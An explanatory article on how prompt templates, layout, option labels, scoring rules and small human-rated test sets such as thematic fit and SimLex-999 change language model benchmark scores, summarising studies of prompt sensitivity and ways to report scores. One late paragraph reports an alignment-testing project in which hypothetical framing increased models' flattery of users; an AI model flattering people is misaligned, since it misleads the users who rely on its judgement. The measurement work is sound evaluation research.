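# Prompt wording and small test sets: what language model benchmark scores can show

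## How a benchmark score is produced and where wording enters

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a procedure for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots, which work by continuing the text they receive. Each test question or rated example is called an item. An evaluator gives the model every item, marks each reply and combines the marks into one score, such as 81% correct. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between products.

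People usually treat the score as a property of the model, but it depends just as much on the procedure. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and wrote the score of a model $m$ on a benchmark $b$ as five nested operations:

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $P$ turns its items into prompts, $I$ runs the model, $E$ extracts and marks the answers, and $A$ combines the marks. Changing any of these can change $S$ while $m$ stays the same. In the worst cases of the audit, a single setting moved a score by more than 80 percentage points. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls these decisions the "evaluation protocol" and tells evaluators to record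 them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, says consistent practice is only beginning to emerge.

### One item, from dataset to score

Thematic fit is how well a noun suits a role in an event. One test item pairs the verb "eat" with the noun "fork" in the role of instrument. *Thematic Fit Bits* (2021) gives the similar example of "sword" as an instrument for "cut". In 2001 the psychologist Todd Ferretti and colleagues published ratings for 248 items of this form, collected from 58 students on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating serves as the answer key.

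The dataset holds only the three words and the rating, so the evaluator has to build a question around them. The fixed text around every item is the prompt template. In *Uncovering Autoregressive LLM Knowledge of Thematic Fit in Event Representation*, Alshemali, Bauer and Marton (2024) used a template that reads roughly as follows for the fork item: given the predicate "eat", how well does the argument "fork" fit the Instrument role? A further instruction fixed the form of the reply, either a number from 0 to 1 or one of five labels from "Unlikely/Impossible" to "Perfect".

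Many other templates would have posed the same task. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote 550 prompts to explore such alternatives. For judging film reviews, their versions include "Do you find this movie review positive?", the same request as a command, the same question in the passive, and copies with "appraisal" or "critique" in place of "review". The correct answer for a given film review is the same in every version. Such prompts are meaning-preserving variants, and prompt sensitivity is the change in answers or scores from one variant to another.

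The evaluator also decides whether to include solved examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the item. A few-shot prompt first shows some solved items, which convey both the task and the expected format. The evaluator must choose these examples and their order, and either choice can change the answers. However, Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models*, cite independent tests in which few-shot prompts did no better than zero-shot ones on some tasks.

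A step-by-step prompt, also called a chain-of-thought prompt, has the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. For thematic fit, Alshemali and colleagues had the model list the noun's properties, the properties the role calls for, the roles the noun would be likely to fill, and the matches and gaps between noun and role. The model then gave a rating. Many current models produce such reasoning without a special prompt, and the evaluator instead chooses a "reasoning effort" setting.

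Next the model runs. It produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and picks a token. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how much chance enters the pick:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most probable token, and at zero the software picks that token. Repeated runs can still differ at zero, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. The evaluator also sets a maximum length, and a reply that hits the limit may stop before it reaches the rating.

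Suppose the model writes, "A fork suits this role very well, so I would give it 0.95 out of 1." A script has to find the rating. If it takes the first number, it reads 0.95, and if it takes the last, it reads 1. A script that accepts only the requested format finds nothing, and the evaluator must decide whether to count the item as wrong, drop it or run it again. Outsiders often cannot check how evaluators handled such answers. Laskar and colleagues cite a count of 212 evaluation papers in which about 91% made their prompts available but only 53% made their code available.

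Free-form answers are even harder to score, because many different sentences can express the same correct answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem. The best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. Evaluators work around this by restricting the possible answers (usually to multiple choice), paying people to mark, or using an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct.

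The last step combines the results for each item into one score. When answers are either right or wrong, a right answer gets 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and the score is the average. Thematic fit items have no right or wrong answers, so Alshemali and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from -1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). People rated from 1 to 7 and the model from 0 to 1, but this difference does not in itself affect the correlation, which depends only on order.

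The form of the answer can affect the score, though. Suppose people rate fork, spoon, chopsticks and napkin as instruments of eating at 6.8, 6.5, 4.9 and 2.1, and a model gives 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30. The orders agree, so the rank correlation is 1. If the evaluator asks for labels instead, the model might label fork and spoon "Perfect", chopsticks "High" and napkin "Low". The tie lowers the correlation to 0.95, although the model may still have the information needed to rank fork above spoon.

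### Answers read from probabilities

An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities does not need a written reply at all. In log-likelihood scoring, the software attaches each answer option to the prompt in turn and adds up the log probabilities of the option's tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an option $y$ with $m$ tokens,

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

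The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer.

Biderman and colleagues describe several decisions implicit in this rule, including whether to adjust for length. Every extra token adds a negative term, so the plain sum tends to favour short options. If "fork" is a single token with probability 0.30 and "chopsticks" is two tokens with probability 0.5 each, "fork" has the higher sum, since 0.30 is more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But "chopsticks" scores higher when each sum is divided by the number of tokens. Both versions are in common use.

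The evaluator can also score just the letter in front of an option. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a letter is far simpler to predict than a full answer of several tokens. Another variant, in *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), gives the model only the correct answer and records how probable it is, without marking anything right or wrong.

Log-likelihood scoring always yields an answer. Leidinger and colleagues recorded which of the permitted words had the highest probability, even if some other word was more probable. A model that would have refused or digressed in writing still gets a score, so log-likelihood scoring and scoring of written text can disagree about the same model on the same item. Evaluators cannot always choose between the two methods, because many companies do not release their models' probabilities. If one model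 in a comparison is scored from probabilities and another from written text, the gap between their scores reflects both the difference between the models and the difference between the scoring methods.

### Why a model responds to wording at all

Every probability in the formula above is conditional on the entire prompt, $x$, which includes the question, the line breaks, the option labels and the words just before the answer. The calculation does not treat the task separately from its wording and formatting. Training pushes prompts with the same meaning towards similar answers, but it does not guarantee that the answers match.

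Leidinger and colleagues report two patterns from earlier research. Models tend to over-predict label words that occur often in the prompt, appear near its end or are frequent in the training text. In addition, acceptable answers that are missing from the list of options take probability away from the listed ones, an effect called surface-form competition. For example, if the permitted label is "High", some of the probability for that judgement may go to "very good".

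A toy example with invented numbers shows how a label alone can decide whether an answer is marked correct. A multiple-choice version of the fork item asks which noun best fits as the instrument of eating and lists plate, fork, kitchen and pizza, labeled A to D in that order. The evaluator then changes the labels to 1 to 4. Suppose the model gives "1" twice the weight it gave "A", for reasons unrelated to eating (perhaps "1" often follows "Answer:" in the training text), and the other three weights stay the same. The weights now total 1.30, so dividing each by 1.30 makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

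| Option | Probability, labels A to D | Weight after the switch | Probability, labels 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plate | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| fork | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| kitchen | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| pizza | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The top answer is now plate, and the mark falls from 1 to 0. Any factor above 0.42/0.30 = 1.4 would have caused this. If fork had started at 0.80 and plate at 0.10, the factor would have had to exceed 8, so a change of format mostly affects items whose two leading options have similar probabilities. The effect also depends on how the answer is picked. With sampling at temperature 1, the switch would have lowered the chance of a correct answer from 42% to 32%, whereas always taking the most probable option turns a right answer into a wrong one. On other items the correct option comes first and gains from the switch, so the average can stay the same while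 many individual marks change.

Vague instructions cause a different problem, because they leave the task itself unclear. Ferretti's students rated how common it is for someone to use each thing "to perform the eating action". The template for the models has them rate how well a noun fits a role. Fingers are a very common means of eating but arguably a poor fit for the role of a tool, so a model could answer the second question sensibly and lose marks because the answer key is based on the first. Role names can also be unclear. In some of the datasets Alshemali and colleagues used, the role was "Arg1", a code from PropBank, a project that labels the participants in events by number. They suspected that the models weren't connecting the code to PropBank, and adding the word "PropBank" to the prompt raised the results by two to three points. This gain is not clear evidence of prompt sensitivity,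 since the edit told the models what the task was. Before blaming a model for inconsistency, an evaluator needs to check that the correct answer is the same under both prompts.

### Semantic benchmarks and their size

Thematic fit sets are a type of semantic benchmark, which tests knowledge of word or sentence meaning, often against human ratings. SimLex-999, a well-known example, covers how similar two words are in meaning. These sets are small because every item needs a panel of people, whereas an exam question needs only one answer key. The panel is needed because similarity and plausibility come in degrees and people disagree about them.

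*Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) reports that about 50 people rated each of the 999 word pairs in SimLex-999 on a scale from 0 to 7, but the correlation between participants was only 0.67. Agreement also varied with the kind of word, and *SimLex-999* (2014) reports that ratings were most consistent for pairs of adjectives.

Newer sets have the same problem. *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) collected 19,701 human judgements on short stories that contain an ambiguous word, and its final set has 1,899 stories. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports that each rated instance had five judgements when SemEval, a recurring series of shared tests for language software, used this material in 2026. RAW-C, a set of sentence pairs with ambiguous words that *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reused, has 672 pairs.

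SimLex-999, RAW-C and the Ferretti ratings are all in English, and so are the AmbiStory narratives, as *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) notes. *Multi-SimLex* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) reports that similarity ratings existed for only a narrow range of mostly well-resourced languages, and that the sets were often small, with 500 pairs for Turkish and 300 for Finnish. Translating the English items is not enough, because languages divide up meanings differently. English uses "skin" for both the body and fruit, while Italian uses *pelle* for the body and *buccia* for fruit. A translated pair therefore needs new ratings from speakers of that language, which means paying for another panel. Vulić and colleagues collected such ratings for 1,888 pairs in each of 12 languages.

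Small size also limits what an evaluator can do with the prompt. Alshemali and colleagues judged their sets too small to split, which left no separate items on which to tune the wording. Anyone who reports a score on such a set, or relies on one, has four questions to answer:

- Which prompts did the evaluator run, and would others with the same meaning have led to the same conclusion?
- How did the model's output become a mark, and could the scoring rule account for the result?
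- How much elicitation did each model get, that is, how much work went into finding prompts and settings under which it could show what it can do?
- How many items did the benchmark contain, and what kind of language did they sample?

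## How far scores move when only the wording changes

Published estimates of prompt sensitivity range from less than half a percentage point to more than 75 points. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers changed. Some reworded the question without changing its meaning, some changed only the layout, such as the option labels or line breaks, and others added typos or stray characters. Papers often report all of these as prompt sensitivity. The largest figures come from layout changes, mostly on small or older models. Rewording has usually lowered scores by much less, although GPT-5 is an exception.

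### Changes of layout

The best-known figure, 76 points, comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which studied layout alone. The researchers wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats made up of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the descriptor's capitalisation, the separator, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options (letters or Roman numerals, round or square brackets). It never replaces a descriptor with another word, so equivalent formats always ask the same question.

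The team took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and drew 10 random formats for each. The few-shot examples and their order stayed fixed. For a set of formats $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and a dataset $D$, they reported the gap between the best and the worst accuracy $m$:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

The models were LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5, so these results are for the 2023 generation of models. The largest spread, 76 points, was for LLaMA-2-13B. The average spread was about 10 points and the median 7.5. In a fifth of the tasks, every LLaMA-2 setting had a spread of at least 15 points. Larger models, extra few-shot examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not remove the effect. For GPT-3.5, the team searched 320 formats per task, dividing the search equally between looking for the best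 format and looking for the worst. The median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum 56.

The spread between the best and worst formats grows with the number of formats tried, which makes it easy to misread. If scores across formats followed a bell curve, the best and worst of 10 formats would lie about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of 30 about 4.1. A spread of 7.5 points from 10 formats would then correspond to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and two evaluators who each picked one format at random would differ by a little under 3 points on average. For someone reading a typical score, that average difference is more useful than the 76-point figure, though the bell curve is only a rough guide and a few formats can do far worse than the rest.

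Differences of this size can still change which model scores higher. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same format does not make a comparison fair.

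*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied several features of the prompt together. It combined 6 kinds of option label, 7 separators, 6 orders of the options, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and prompts with or without solved examples, which makes 6,552 possible prompts per question. It applied these to 7,800 questions from 78 datasets and published about 250 million outputs. It tested small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families.

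OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short text, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so confusion alone cannot explain a score of 1%. Some of the option orders put the correct answer in the same position every time. The model may have kept picking one position, which would make nearly all of its answers right or nearly all of them wrong under those orders.

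To isolate the effect of phrasing, Habba and colleagues averaged each phrasing's accuracy over all the other choices. Mistral's accuracy still differed by 8 points between phrasings. Of these results, this one is closest to the choice an evaluator faces when writing a template, because the 13 phrasings were alternative instructions around the same questions. Adding solved examples to the prompt narrowed the range of scores, but it often stayed above 20 points.

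Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character between one solved example and the next. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The team could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the character. Larger size did not reduce the effect. On a test of common sense, the gap was 29.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 40 for the 70B version.

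GPT-4o, released in 2024, had the widest spread on MMLU, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". But its mean over the 30 characters was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8, which means the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The 46-point gap is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary choice of separator. Su and colleagues also found that telling the model which character separates the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points. Some of the original loss may therefore have come from prompts that left it unclear where one example ended and the next began, which is closer to a vague instruction than to a harmless change of style.

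### Rewording, typos and padding compared

The studies so far provide little evidence about the stronger commercial models, and most of them don't compare rewording with other changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026; revised October 2026) tested two of these models and made that comparison. It used eight public benchmarks: six multiple-choice sets (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA), the coding test HumanEval and the arithmetic test GSM8K. The commercial models were Claude Opus 4.5 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. The open ones were three Llama models (versions 3.1 and 3.3) and three Qwen 3 models.

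The changes fell into four groups:

- *Rewording.* GPT-4o paraphrased the question in three ways: by changing words, by changing sentence structure, or freely.
- *Word-level changes.* These were typos, deleted function words, extra spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words and split words.
- *Padding.* The team put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
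- *Added text.* The prompt gained a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.

Romanou and colleagues counted a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to answer it. They checked the four riskiest word-level changes most closely. An LLM judge compared 2,400 pairs of original and altered questions and flagged five, in which the change had altered a critical phrase, for instance by splitting "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. Three annotators also rated the paraphrases on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5.

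The table gives the loss in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, for prompts without solved examples. A negative number is a gain. The paper's summary reports the worst variant in each group, which favours small groups because the worst of six variants tends to be worse than the worst of three. The table therefore also gives the average over all variants, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

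| Kind of change | Opus 4.5, worst | Opus 4.5, average | GPT-5, worst | GPT-5, average | Llama 3.3 70B, worst | Llama 3.3 70B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording (3 variants) | 0.38 | 0.13 | 5.66 | 5.01 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Word-level changes (6) | 6.49 | 3.22 | 9.32 | 5.53 | 7.49 | 3.81 |
| Padding (3) | 1.87 | -0.20 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 6.65 | 3.16 |
| Added text (3) | 1.56 | 1.04 | 4.75 | 4.28 | 1.88 | 1.43 |

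Rewording barely changed Opus 4.5's score. The largest drop, 6.49 points, came from random runs of spaces, and typos lowered the score by 4.28 points. The typos were much denser than most users would produce, since the software gave each word a 50% chance of being altered. Treating the 6.49-point drop as the effect of "different wording" would overstate the effect of rewording on Opus 4.5 about seventeenfold.

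GPT-5's result is harder to interpret. Rewording lowered its score by an average of 5.0 points, close to the 5.5 from word-level damage. But almost every other edit except padding had a similar effect. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered the score by 3.7 points and a persona by 4.0, though neither changes the words of the question. Some of the rewording loss may therefore reflect a general difference between the original run and the altered ones. The team ran each prompt only once, so we cannot separate the effect of an edit from ordinary variation between runs. The loss also varied greatly between benchmarks. When the team resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's rewording loss ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points, against 0 to 1.5 for Opus 4.5. The result also applies to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting that evaluators often choose to save money. The model might have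 done better with more reasoning.

The small rewording effect for the other models may not carry over to an evaluator's choice of template, for two reasons. First, Romanou and colleagues reworded the questions, whereas an evaluator who compares templates rewords the instructions around them. Second, a language model wrote the paraphrases. The team suggests that this may have made the questions easier, by standardising the language or because models do better on text written by models. Two of the Llama 3.1 models did gain about 2 to 3 points on the reworded questions.

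Padding, by contrast, barely affected the commercial models but lowered scores by up to 16.5 points for Qwen 3 8B and 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Quotation marks around the prompt caused both of these maximum drops. They don't change the wording, but a combined "prompt sensitivity" score would count them as if they did. Some of the losses may also come from how a script marks the answers rather than from the answers themselves.

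On HumanEval, word-level changes that are harmless to a human reader lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the changes into their programs, writing a variable such as "number" with a space in the middle, so the programs no longer ran, though their logic was often still right. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, but added text raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%.

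Romanou and colleagues also checked whether the changes reordered the six open models. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. That counts even a swap between two neighbours, so the rank correlations are more informative. When prompts had no solved examples, the average Spearman correlation between the original and new rankings was 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of rewording. In a list of six, two separate swaps of neighbours give 0.89. Padding with quotation marks lowered the correlation to 0.67, and padding with line breaks lowered it to 0.63. Rewording therefore tends to reshuffle models that were close together, which is still a problem for anyone choosing between two of them.

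### Reasoning, size and newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested whether reasoning step by step makes a model less sensitive to changes in the prompt. They gave Opus 4.5 step-by-step prompts with three kinds of word-level damage: typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Without the steps, the damage lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a loss of 2.79 points. With them, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a loss of 2.38 points. The steps therefore raised accuracy by about a point but reduced the loss by only 0.41 points. (These losses may be smaller than those in the table partly because this analysis left out questions for which the script could not extract an answer.) An LLM judge also rated the written reasoning lower when the prompts were damaged. If a model misreads the question at the start, it may reason carefully about the wrong problem.

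Two later papers found that reasoning can make models more sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 100 items, with and without simulated keyboard errors. The standard and thinking modes had almost the same accuracy on clean text, but the thinking mode lost 14.7 points on average when errors were added, the largest loss among the commercial systems compared. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic problems and least on yes/no reading questions. This result is about typos, and 100 items is a small sample.

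*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested rewording on vision-language reward models, which score recorded behaviour against a written instruction. When the instruction was paraphrased, reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more stable and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less stable. Within a model family, larger versions tended to be more sensitive to the paraphrasing. Scoring recorded behaviour is quite different from answering exam questions, so the sizes of these effects may not transfer to exam-style benchmarks. Still, the mixed results make it unsafe to assume that turning on reasoning will fix sensitivity to wording.

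Some results cover slightly newer models but are weaker evidence about wording. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) compared a specialised search system with general models on paraphrased questions. GPT-5.5 scored 77, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74 and the specialised system scored 66, a different ranking from the main comparison. But the paraphrased questions were not part of the main comparison, so the ranking may have changed because the questions were different, not because they were reworded. Opus 4.7 also wrote the paraphrases, which could have given it an advantage.

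All of these numbers come from models at least one generation older than the leading models of December 2026. They do not support a simple forecast for the newer models, because Opus 4.5 was much less sensitive to rewording than GPT-5, released the same year, and neither larger size nor reasoning reliably reduced sensitivity across the studies.

### The effect depends on the task

Most of the work above uses questions with one right answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared such questions with opinion questions of the kind found in surveys. They used three datasets of each type and models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, without giving exact versions. Since an opinion question has no answer key, they measured consistency in place of accuracy. If a model gives answer $y$ to item $i$ under $n_i(y)$ of the $N_i$ variants,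 its consistency on that item is

$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

A model that gives the same answer under eight of ten variants has a consistency of 0.8, whether or not that answer is right. Averaged over all changes, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. The gap depended heavily on the kind of change:

| Kind of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
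|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| New option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Swapping in near-synonyms had almost the same effect on opinion questions as on questions with a right answer. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered consistency by 5 points more on opinion questions, and changing the layout lowered it by 13 points more. Kamal and colleagues suggest that a known right answer keeps the model's answers stable, whereas on an opinion question the model may treat the wording or the options as a hint about how to respond.

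The figures for option order warrant some caution. A model's consistency on a factual item can't be lower than its accuracy across the variants, because the correct answer is one of the answers counted. So a consistency of 0.485 means the models answered fewer than half of the reordered factual questions correctly. Small models could score that low, but the figure is low enough to justify checking how the team matched answers to options after moving them.

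Thematic fit items fall between the two types because their answer key averages the ratings of people who disagree. If the explanation by Kamal and colleagues is right, these items should be more sensitive to layout and instructions than exam questions are. Their experiment did not include thematic fit items, so this is a guess.

The evidence for medical questions is limited. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports small declines after rewording, with GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses falling from 99% to between 94% and 96%. But the test used old models and about 100 questions, and valid responses were not always correct.

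Alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as dishonesty or flattery, have given noisy results. In a small project in 2026, researchers made 26 variations of seven prompts and ran them on 14 models. They repeated each original prompt 20 times to compare the effect of a variation with the ordinary differences between reruns. On the flattery test, variations moved the scores of almost all models by more than reruns did. On the tests of honesty and persuasion, the difference was less clear. Neither more capable models nor smaller changes to the prompt consistently gave more stable scores. The clearest pattern was that framing a request as hypothetical increased flattery, especially in weaker models. But this framing arguably changes what is being asked, so the increase may not be prompt sensitivity at all. The project used only two or three base prompts per test, so it could not show much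 about alignment tests in general.

### Changes hidden by the average, and training against them

An average can stay the same while individual marks change, as with the switch of option labels described earlier. Suppose a model gets the fork item right and the napkin item wrong with template A, and does the reverse with template B. It scores 50% with both, so comparing the scores shows no sensitivity to wording, even though both answers changed.

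Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis posted in October 2026, measured how common this is. Let $s_{jl}$ be the score on item $j$ under template $l$, for $m$ items. The thesis compares the gap between the best and worst template for the whole dataset with the average gap for single items:

$$\text{span}_{\text{glob}} = \max_l \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{jl} - \min_l \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{jl}, \qquad \text{span}_{\text{loc}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \left(\max_l s_{jl} - \min_l s_{jl}\right)$$

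The interaction fraction is $1 - \text{span}_{\text{glob}}/\text{span}_{\text{loc}}$. In the example with the fork and the napkin, the fraction is 1 because the dataset gap is 0 and the item gap is 1. If template A had been right on both items and template B wrong on both, the fraction would be 0.

Across 11 datasets and four small models, an average of 54% of the item-level gap disappeared when Sadrieh looked only at total scores. On WiC, a semantic benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, that fraction was between 51% and 93%, depending on the model. On HellaSwag it was about 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly all items. The measure somewhat exaggerates ordinary disagreement, since one template out of nine giving a different answer is enough to produce the full gap on an item. Even so, two templates with equal scores on a semantic benchmark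 may lead to different answers on many of its items.

Sadrieh then tried to remove this sensitivity through training. The usual approach is to train a model on several phrasings of each example and average their gradients. Each phrasing's gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each of the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total size of the adjustment.

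The thesis proposes a method called Prompt-TIES to reduce this conflict. For each phrasing, it discards the smallest 20% of the adjustments. For each parameter, it then finds the direction with the larger total adjustment and averages only the adjustments in that direction. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards a random 20% instead. Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, whose tasks did not appear in training.

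On the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, both methods roughly halved the variance between templates on the same item. This advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and suspects that gradients from LoRA cannot be merged parameter by parameter. But the experiment does not separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size.

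Greater stability also did not always mean better answers. Sadrieh examined six questions on which an ordinarily trained Llama 3.2 1B had been especially unstable. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. Mixing all phrasings at random gave the highest average score on three of the four models, though without the same gain in stability.

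The score gap between the best and worst templates for a whole dataset hardly shrank. Across the training methods, it was still 34% of the average score for Llama 3.1 8B and 57% for Llama 3.2 1B. So even with models trained on many phrasings, an evaluator who runs a single template could get a very different score than another reasonable template would give.

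## Choosing the prompts to test and the score to report

When scores depend on the template, an evaluator has to decide whether to report performance under one stated prompt, a typical prompt, the best prompt or the worst. The evaluator should decide before the first run, because someone who has already seen the scores can, even unintentionally, pick the quantity that favours a preferred model.

### What the score should stand for

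A score under one stated prompt takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. It suits a team that has already settled on a template and only wants to know whether a new model does better with it. It is a poor basis for general claims, because another template might have reversed the result. The template that comes with a benchmark may not be typical either. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) compared one benchmark's original instructions with a large set of paraphrases on four early OpenAI models. The original instructions scored above the estimated average in 72.5% of cases. For one of the models, davinci, they scored 21 points higher on average.

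The average score over many prompts is usually the best choice for comparing models in general, since no model gains much from a template that happens to suit it. But the average doesn't show how much a model's score varies between prompts. A model that scores 70% under every prompt has the same average as one that scores 95% under half of them and 45% under the rest. The average also depends on which prompts are included, so the average over templates that researchers wrote may differ from the average over what customers type.

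A product team that puts every request into a fixed template needs only the best template's score, because it can choose which template to use. However, the highest of many scores is partly luck. Suppose ten templates are equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, and the team tries each on 100 items. If the chance errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 77%. In practice the excess would be smaller, because templates tested on the same items share some of the error. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the winning template on new items. If customers write the whole prompt themselves, the team needs the average or the worst score instead.

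Whether a safety assessment needs the score from the best prompt or the worst depends on the danger. The best prompt matters if a model could help someone break into a network, because an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works. The worst prompt matters if the model might behave badly in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term "safety eval" for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to tests of specific capabilities, which puts such tests in the second group. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, allows for both, noting that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Neither score shows how common a result is, since a model that fails under one prompt in a thousand can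 have the same worst score as one that fails under half of them.

### Average, maximum and combined scores

Mizrahi and colleagues turned these needs into formulas. Let $\varepsilon(M,T,i)$ be the score of model $M$ on dataset $T$ under template $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $I$ be the set of templates. The average and maximum performance are

$$\text{AvgP} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \varepsilon(M,T,i), \qquad \text{MaxP} = \max_{i \in I}\, \varepsilon(M,T,i)$$

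Saturation measures how close the average comes to the maximum, and the combined performance score (CPS) multiplies the two:

$$\text{Sat} = 1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP}), \qquad \text{CPS} = \text{Sat} \times \text{MaxP}$$

They recommend the average for developers presenting a new model, the maximum for teams building one application, and the combined score for anyone choosing a model for a platform with many different tasks. The table shows all three scores, plus the minimum, for two invented models on five prompts.

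| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Maximum | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Saturation | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Combined | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Minimum | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Model A has the higher maximum, but Model B does better on every other measure. A's saturation is 1 − (0.86 − 0.68) = 0.82, and multiplying by 0.86 gives a combined score of 0.71. Model A is the better choice for a team that can use prompt 2 for every request, provided its lead holds on new items. An evaluator who ran only prompt 5 would have called the models equal.

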